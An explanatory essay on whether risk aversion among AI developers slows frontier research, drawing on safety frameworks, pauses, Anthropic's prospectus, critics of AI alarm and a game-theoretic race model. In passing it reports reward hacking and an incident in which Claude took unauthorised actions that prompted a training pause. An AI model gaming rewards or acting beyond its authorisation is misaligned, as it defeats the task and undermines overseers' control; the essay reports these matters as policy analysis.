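# Does risk aversion among AI developers slow frontier research?

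## The question, and what could count as an answer

Risk aversion is a willingness to give up some expected gain to avoid a possible harm. For AI developers, the harm may be to the public, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, or to the developer, as when customers and officials stop trusting it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, paused parts of their training and kept some new models off the market, citing safety. Some years earlier, Google had withheld a chatbot from the public. Observers disagree about whether such decisions slow the most advanced research or only change what outsiders see of it. Answering this factual question doesn't require deciding whether a slower pace would be good.

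Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. Frontier research aims to produce models more capable than any that exist, rather than to sell or refine existing ones. A company can therefore do frontier research quickly while being slow to sell its models, or the reverse.

### Who builds frontier models, and how

Few companies do frontier AI research. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that five developers, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, alongside the chipmaker Nvidia. Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI alone dominate progress at the frontier. Chinese developers follow with models that anyone can download and run. Most of the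 evidence on caution comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the sample is small.

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of data on many thousands of chips that run for weeks or months. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may find a way to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this "reward hacking" among the behaviours that grow more dangerous as models learn to carry out cyberattacks.

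Testers probe the model during training and again when it is complete. At about this point the developer's own staff usually start using it, which matters a great deal for research. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If AI systems came to build more capable successors with less and less human work, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. Release to outsiders comes last. General release makes a model available to any customer, while a restricted release admits only chosen users. OpenAI planned to combine the two for a model named Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would soon be available but that only a small group of testers would at first have its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

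These stages overlap from one model to the next, so engineers may already be pretraining a model while testers examine its predecessor. Anthropic told prospective investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model must have before work continues if it reaches certain capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and others followed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such rules "if-then commitments" because the company commits to a certain precaution if a model turns out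 to have a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. When early tests suggested that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI slowed its development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, however, and Karnofsky found them often vague and openly provisional. Companies can also rewrite them. Obsolete reported that Anthropic released a model at its third safety level in 2025 without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date.

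### Four motives for holding back

Fear of catastrophe, reputational damage, lawsuits or regulators can lead a company to the same delay as ordinary commercial trouble. Anthropic listed all of these in the 335-page prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of those pages.

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned of a reputational risk, that a serious incident involving any frontier model, including a rival's, could damage the whole industry. Reputational pressure is the expected loss of trust among customers, staff, investors or officials if a company's AI does harm or the company looks reckless. Anthropic's second warning implies that a developer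 can feel this pressure without having done anything wrong.

The legal motive for caution is that injured parties could sue or officials could intervene. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted Anthropic's admission that its insurance might not be adequate. In August 2026, when OpenAI halted some internal work on Astra, members of Congress were already promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (2026). But fear of officials does not always favour caution. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety might bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing. That worry gives a company a reason to speak less about danger, whatever it does in the laboratory.

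Commercial trouble, most commonly a shortage of computing power, can slow a developer that has no fear of AI. An analyst explained in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that if data centres open late, Anthropic must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere. A developer in that position might postpone a release or a training run, and would lose nothing by describing the decision as prudent.

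Risk aversion covers the first three motives and excludes the shortage of chips. Those three motives are hard to separate in practice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed one pretraining run for more than a month to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The same security measures guard against both public danger, since a thief might use a stolen model to attack people, and business loss, since he might sell it or give it to a competitor.

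What a company does during a delay is some clue to why it delayed. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from its frontier teams to safety-related work. A chip shortage alone would hardly call for that. But the blogger thezvi cautions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious, for good or ill.

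### What caution can delay

Caution can delay a model's release, its use inside the company, the training of its successors, or spending on the chips and buildings that training requires. A release hold keeps a finished or nearly finished model from general release, though research may continue. A training pause stops or postpones training. A delay in internal use falls between the two. Anthropic adopted a small version of this delay in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

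What a developer fears partly determines which of these it delays. OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model like Astra could do serious harm. A malicious customer could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Keeping the model from customers addresses misuse by customers but does little about a model that misbehaves on the company's own network, so OpenAI applies the second concern to internal development as well as to release. Theft is a concern even earlier, because there are weights to steal as soon as pretraining begins.

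Spending is the slowest to respond. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes reporting that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, under contracts it mostly cannot cancel. A pause of some weeks changes how the company uses those machines but not how much it owes for them.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model on 1 March, but its managers hold it until 1 July because testers find it alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks. Customers see a four-month delay. Anyone tracking the laboratory by its products would see no progress from March to July, then a jump.

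The laboratory's researchers, however, have had the model since 1 March and have used it to write code and plan experiments. They have lost no time, and may have gained some, because chips that would have served customers are free for research. If the managers had barred the researchers from using the model too, the delay would depend on how much it speeds their work. If it makes them 20% faster, they do as much in four months with it as in 4.8 months without it. A four-month ban would set them back 0.8 months of work at their old pace, which they could make up in about three weeks once they had the model.

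The laboratory had planned its next training run for 1 May. If the run starts on that date, the hold has not delayed it. If it starts on 1 June because the engineers spent the spring building safeguards, the hold has delayed frontier research by a month, a quarter of the delay that customers noticed.

Press reports often blur these differences. Rojas made clear that Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, announced on 30 November 2026, left its existing products untouched. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) covered the same decision, but the publisher's summary of the article described it as a delayed release. OpenAI did delay a release that autumn, and it had separately paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Counting these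 two decisions as one would mismeasure both.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The claim that caution slowed research by a month depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the caution (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Medical trials use a control group of similar patients who do not take the drug, but we have no equivalent company to compare with OpenAI that carried on training.

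Rivals make a poor substitute, because the same events make them cautious too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after incidents of its own, so a comparison of the two companies would be between two cautious developers. Rivals also react to each other. In the invented example, if a competitor had released an equally capable model on 1 May, the public would have waited two months for such a model, and the laboratory would have lost its lead, the time by which its best model was ahead of the nearest rival's. Even an exact starting date for a training run is weaker evidence of delay than it seems, because engineers may use the wait to make improvements that let the run finish sooner.

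Much of the record comes from the developers themselves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the day it begins. A developer may also slant its account differently for different readers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A few weeks earlier, thezvi had read the company's prospectus and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both accounts could be honest and still mislead readers about how much Anthropic gave up.

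As one remedy, Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, who would check whether a company follows the practices it claims (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

Opinions are easier to collect than evidence of behaviour, and the two can conflict. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international system capable of slowing AI development. The signatories also acknowledged that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing alone, so signing is not evidence that someone works less or has looked for another job. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up.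 The release did not strictly contradict his call, since he had not asked anyone to stop training or releasing models, although critics thought it did. Still, the episode shows that a call for restraint is a poor guide to a company's release schedule.

The last difficulty is that fear of AI and the success of AI rose in the same years, and for the same reason. A model that finds security flaws experts have missed for decades both alarms people and attracts buyers. Suppose such an advance adds $50 billion to investment and the alarm it causes removes $5 billion. An observer would see more fear and $45 billion more investment, and might wrongly conclude that fear increases investment.

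Share prices are similarly ambiguous evidence of what delay costs a developer. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of its November announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The best evidence would come from natural experiments, in which an outside event slows one developer but not a similar one. The nearest case in 2026 was a set of US export restrictions on two Anthropic models, which the Commerce Department lifted in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays Politico's reporting. The government imposed the limit, so Anthropic's own motives do not confound the comparison. But officials did not pick the company at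 random. They had been in dispute with it for months, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Such a case can also show only the effects of a restriction, not how often fear leads a company to restrict itself.

Measurements by outsiders with access to a developer's systems are the next most reliable evidence, provided that the developer does not control what the outsiders publish. Anthropic, for instance, blacked out most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluation group, found most informative in its 2026 study of the company. Dated events that anyone can check, such as product launches and signed contracts, are about as reliable, but they are much better evidence about release and spending than about training.

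Statements made under legal liability rank somewhat lower. The State of AI notes that warnings of catastrophe had long helped Anthropic's brand, whereas managers are legally liable for what they tell buyers of the stock in a prospectus. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which doubts nearly everything else about the pretraining delay, accepts that the company moved something. But companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, so a prospectus is better evidence that a delay took place than that it mattered.

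Surveys and petitions record what people are willing to say, usually when they risk little by saying it. The weakest evidence comes from essays, interviews and posts by people with a stake in the answer. Both developers and their critics have such a stake, and some critics sell newsletters based on their suspicions. A statement gains weight when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when a company that hopes to attract investors admits that its own safety measures may let competitors get ahead.

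## Two opposite claims about fear: that it deters money and people, and that it attracts them

Fear of AI may already have changed how much money and talent the field has, even before any developer decides to pause. Some observers think talk of catastrophe scares away the investors, customers and engineers that research depends on. Others think worry about AI has attracted money and people, and that several leading laboratories exist because of it.

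### Jensen Huang's case that alarm does damage

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the podcast No Priors in January 2026 that "we've done a lot of damage" through "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative", according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in disaster. Huang said that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", more productive and more useful to society. He asked why people in the industry were urging governments to write regulations that would "suffocate startups". He also called their intentions "deeply conflicted", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. But he granted that doomers were making "a lot of very sensible"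 points, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques well respected people*.

Huang was milder in March, when an interviewer asked how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He praised the desire to warn people about the technology but added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

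Around the start of May, Jensen Huang told the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, that it would be "hurtful" to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the country then needed more of them than ever. Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* that Huang also found it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He attributed such forecasts to chief executives who think they know everything.

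By July, Jensen Huang was calling it "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). He said the greater danger was scaring workers and companies away from using AI. He feared that Washington would overreact, slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive edge.

Losing investors, graduates or business customers would affect research in different ways. Only the January claim is directly about money for building AI. If companies are slow to adopt AI, developers earn less and may later have less to spend on research, but this effect is less direct. In May Huang spoke only of what would happen if graduates stayed away. Ma cites data from the hiring site Indeed showing that demand for software engineers was rising, but this doesn't show what graduates had decided.

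Huang has an obvious interest here, because Nvidia sells the chips that much of the investors' money buys. Gizmodo wrote that his fortune had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began and suspected him of "padding his bottom line". Nvidia also supplies Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies most associated with the warnings he dislikes. He could still be right, since a supplier to the whole industry would be among the first to notice if frightened customers cancelled their orders. But in the published accounts he names no customer who did so, and no investor who withdrew. Gizmodo also pointed out that he never explained how spending more on infrastructure would make AI safer.

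Huang's argument also seems inconsistent. He told Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", which implies that their warnings are self-serving. But a self-interested executive would be unlikely to scare off his own investors. Huang may mean that the warnings hurt startups and help established developers. That would be a serious complaint about competition, but it wouldn't show that frontier research slows, since established developers do most of it.

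### Robert Atkinson and the fear of another AI winter

Robert Atkinson made a similar argument a decade earlier, when far less money was going into AI. He is the founder and president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours policies to speed up innovation. In the summer of 2015, soon after Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking said that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity, he spoke on a panel summarised in ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). He agreed that work on safety precautions should begin, but warned that harping on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that would halt progress.

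That December his think tank nominated "alarmists" about AI for its annual mock prize, the Luddite Award, and in January 2016 they won with 27% of a public vote. In the announcement by ITIF (2016), Atkinson said that science-fiction scenarios spook "policymakers and the public" and so erode support for research, development and adoption. He said both public and private investment would probably suffer. By June his emphasis had shifted to policymakers. In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) saw a real risk that they would try to slow AI down. He urged them to follow an "innovation principle" instead, dealing with risks if and when they arose.

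Atkinson and Huang disagree about how fear affects funding for AI safety. Atkinson, quoted at the time by Gizmodo's Australian site, thought that a continuing campaign against AI could dry up research funding "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". On that forecast, fear shifts money towards safety. Huang says that fear drives away the investment that would make AI safer. The small sums on record from 2015 fit Atkinson's forecast better. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) report that Musk had recently given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that the Leverhulme Foundation, a British charity, had followed with $15 million.

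Researchers had older reasons to be nervous about funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its promoters had promised, and the government used his report to justify ending support for AI research at most British universities. In 1984 two American researchers who had lived through the cuts of the 1970s described how an AI winter, a period when the field loses funding and interest, develops. They said pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders then cut their budgets severely, and serious research ends.

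Some researchers concluded that the field should not discuss AI's dangers at all. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists this as the "Keep it Quiet" objection, which holds that public discussion of AI risk might reduce funding, invite regulation and bring on another AI winter. He reports that when he and a colleague wrote about people who might build malevolent AI on purpose, senior researchers contacted them, worried that publishing might affect the development and funding of AI research. His account shows that these researchers feared for their funding, but it doesn't show that anyone lost funding.

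The winters are a poor precedent for what Atkinson and Huang predict. Lighthill complained that AI had achieved too little, and the two Americans expected a winter because enthusiasm had outrun results. Someone who fears that AI could overpower humanity believes instead that it will work extremely well. An investor who hears that warning may decide that AI is too dangerous to invest in, or that it is about to become very valuable.

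### What would have to happen for alarm to slow research

For warnings to slow frontier research in the way that Huang and Atkinson describe, several things must happen in turn.

1. Prominent people warn that AI could be catastrophic. Nobody disputes that they do.
2. Investors, customers, graduates or officials take the warning as a reason to hold back. This needs evidence, because the same warning can make AI look like a good investment.
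3. They act on it by withholding money, refusing to buy, choosing other careers or restricting the technology. Only records of what people did can establish this.
4. Nobody else makes up the loss. If a nervous fund turns down an investment and a bolder one takes its place on the same terms, the developer loses nothing.
5. The remaining loss falls on frontier research, and not on marketing, customer support or companies that do no such research.

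Suppose a developer wants to raise $100 billion, frightened investors withhold $10 billion, and others supply $8 billion of that. That leaves the developer $2 billion, or 2%, short. It might cut its sales budget by that amount, and its next model would then still arrive on time. Huang's January claim also requires that investors or developers would have spent some of the missing money on making AI safer.

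Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark gave the best-known reply to Atkinson, in December 2015. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. They pointed out that AI had received record investment over the previous two years, while the debate about its safety heated up. Their largest example was a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, which had launched that month with Musk, one of Atkinson's supposed Luddites, as a major backer. They also thought that silence about the risks could slow research more than debate would, since people might lose confidence in AI if systems failed in public. They cited the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading played a part.

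Investment rose despite the fear, though fear may have slowed the rise. The burden of proof is on those who claim it did, and Atkinson himself had supplied evidence against his case. In announcing the award, he called it an "obvious irony" that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk to advance AI research. If the most famous alarmist was also one of the largest investors, people could fear AI and still invest in it.

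### Laboratories that worried people started

The opposite view is that worry about AI has sped up its development. The subtitle of Longview Investigations' *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* describes how the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating AI. The main evidence is how DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was introduced to an early investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who was among the first to take seriously the idea that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for, and won his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits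 Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

In this story, a community worried about AI provided the meeting place, but that doesn't show that Thiel invested out of worry. The people around Yudkowsky believed in AI's power as well as its danger, and its power alone could be reason enough to invest.

The evidence of motive is stronger for OpenAI. Sam Altman, its co-founder and later chief executive, wrote in 2015 that a superintelligence might choose to discard the human species. According to NonZero Newsletter, the same blog post also listed among AI's main upsides that it might help people upload their minds and live forever in computers. Musk had warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", according to If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, and he later founded a second AI company.

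Musk's emails about the launch, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that his worry about AI led him to try to match the biggest spenders in the field. He wanted to announce far more than $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. The emails also weaken Russell and Tegmark's best example, because the billion dollars was a pledge, and Musk chose the figure partly for effect.

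Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees, says he joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on AI's risks and asking himself whether he should be in the field at all. Fear could have driven him out of the field at that point. Instead, he decided that the size of the risk depended on who built AI and how, and that a careful company could set an example that rivals would copy. He concluded that Anthropic could make the world safer than it would be without the company.

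Amodei concedes that this plan has a drawback. Setting an example works better for the leading company, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This is awkward for him because he is asking governments to slow the frontier while accepting that his own company has pushed it forward. He doesn't estimate how much.

Altman made a broader claim on 3 February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few took the goal seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, interpreted the post as a retort, since two months earlier Yudkowsky had in effect blamed Altman and his peers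 for humanity's coming demise. Yudkowsky wanted progress slowed, so crediting him with speeding it up was likely to annoy him. Altman nonetheless knew first-hand why OpenAI was founded. He was less able to judge whether Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else, and he presented that ranking as his opinion.

According to the summary that Digital Scholarship reproduces, the *New York Times* article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the people most afraid of AI decided that they should be the ones to build it, and that distrust among them then set off a spiralling competition. On this account, a founder who thought a rival careless had a reason to start another laboratory, and each new laboratory gave the others a reason to hurry.

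Cade Metz, one of those reporters, also offers an explanation in which fear matters less. In Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, he says that these leaders "believe they alone can build AI safely", which gives them a reason to race ahead. He sees ambition, ego and a desire for influence beneath that belief. If he is right, many of the same people might have built AI companies anyway, and fear mainly gave them a respectable justification.

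Commercial rivalry had also begun before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2012 Google bought a tiny company owned by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who stopped the bidding at $44 million because he preferred Google to its competitors. The bidders had reasons to want AI that did not depend on fearing it. Nobody has measured how much the worried founders of those two labs sped up the race.

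### Whether dire warnings work as advertising

The other argument for acceleration is that warnings can advertise AI companies, whoever makes them. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines it as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. A critic takes a company's boasts at face value and says that such power would be terrible. The audience may forget the objection and remember the power, in which case someone who looks like an opponent has advertised the company.

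Vinsel's idea applies to many technologies, and Vice interviewed him about AI in particular for *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists ways that talk of human extinction can serve a technology company. Such talk makes the product seem powerful and sophisticated, and it draws attention away from present problems such as copyright and surveillance. It also encourages investment, because governments and companies that believe in such power will race to have it first. Even Gizmodo, in the article mocking Huang, had "zero doubt" that companies use the largest risks as a marketing tactic.

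Vinsel's concept of how criticism can go wrong explains regulation better than investment. The clearest case in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* concerns emotion AI, software marketed as able to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a speculative danger, until campaigners turned attention to the harm that existing products do. This case shows how exaggerated fears can misdirect a law, but it isn't evidence that any investor paid more for a company because someone had called its product deadly.

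One common answer is that the people who warn about AI are sincere. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the charge that people like Musk raise alarms to win the race or increase sales. It argues that this charge ignores commercial pressure, which makes the race very hard to stop, so a person may take part in it and still think a warning necessary. That is a fair defence of their motives, but even a sincere warning can attract buyers.

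In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction has raised investment in AI. They examined the claim as one premise of an argument, popular in the press, that doomsday talk distracts from present harms. They accepted that the talk and the investment rose together, citing a count in which funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year. In their simpler explanation, OpenAI's ChatGPT attracted both interest and investment, and the speed of the resulting development then made more people worry. They added that many warnings do not portray AI as all-powerful. Some concern ordinary language models that might help a criminal design a biological weapon, a risk that is unlikely to attract investors.

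The order of events fits their explanation reasonably well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. But warnings had already circulated for years, and annual funding totals are too coarse to separate the effect of a product from the effect of the alarm that followed it. Finding no evidence of a cause is also weaker than finding evidence against one. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which would be embarrassed if its warnings had served as advertising. The argument does not depend on his employer, though, and it rightly leaves the burden of proof with critics who saw two things rise together and named one as the cause.

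Swoboda and colleagues' explanation covers the boom after 2022 but doesn't address the founding stories. If ChatGPT set off the boom, fear may still have contributed indirectly, because worries about AI in 2015 helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. How much fear contributed depends on how soon another company would have released something similar. Google already had its own chatbot but was withholding it from the public.

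## Two opposite claims about restraint: that competition defeats it, and that developers can choose to slow down

In interviews when he left Google in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that the company had been careful with its language models and had kept its chatbot from the public, partly to protect its reputation, but that a company can do this only while it has no close rival. In his account, Google had little choice but to compete once OpenAI had built something similar with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had put it into its search engine.

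People who think competition defeats restraint accept that developers worry about risk. They think this worry stops affecting what a developer does once a rival is close, because a cautious company would lose its place and the technology would arrive anyway. Others reply that the people who run these companies can decide to slow down, alone or by agreement, and that some have already begun to.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's withdrawn promise

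In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every important developer would join. They wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

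No laboratory adopted the pause the letter called for. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans, and he thought the letter missed the point.

Sceptics of restraint treat developers' decision to ignore the letter as proof that competition rules out a pause. Amodei (2026) offers another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He wrote this three years later, and his own company would have had to stop, so he is not a neutral judge. If he is right, though, the episode is weak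 evidence about what developers do when they want to slow down but fear their rivals.

Anthropic's promise to pause came closer to testing that. The company wrote in its first safety framework, in September 2023, that its rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It removed the promise in a new version published in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made similar remarks, suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from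 regulators.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, which a definition quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes as a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Anthropic added that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to be too damaging, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it.

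The promise had never been firm. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old framework contained an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

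Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards or even to stop. This matters for measuring caution, since a strict promise may delay the admission of danger without slowing research. But they think the promise also gave Anthropic a reason to be careful, which it has now lost, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators.

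Some people had taken the promise as binding. One commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had always described such commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses too.

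Anthropic did retain two narrower promises to delay development. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors near that level have contained the risk, until it matches them. OpenAI's Charter contains a similar, older promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

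### Why a lead buys caution

Ten years before Hinton left Google, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the link between a lead and caution mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's speed is its ability minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster equals the winner's level of care.

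A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is between 0 and 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the enmity between the teams grows. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the stronger leads by 0.2, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the stronger team sets its care at 0.4, the weaker can overtake it by cutting its own care to just under 0.2, which gives the weaker team almost a 20% chance of a safe victory instead of none. The stronger team can therefore set its care no higher than its lead of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 would reduce that chance to 50%. Less enmity would also reduce it. If each team valued a rival's safe victory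 half as much as its own, a team leading by 0.2 could set its care at 0.4 without tempting the other to overtake.

Extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* describes another result as surprising, that the risk grows as teams know more about one another. In one case, two teams have full enmity, and their abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own ability, each sets its care at 0.5. Once both abilities are known, the leader's care equals its lead, which averages a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds.

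Hinton's account of Google, and Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is ahead, both fit this model. The size of the lead then matters a great deal. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a leader could slow down for months, but probably not years, before losing its lead.

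The model leaves out some things that might favour caution. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems several times a year and can recover from a late release. In the model, care only slows a developer down, but a real company might also win customers or recruits by being careful.

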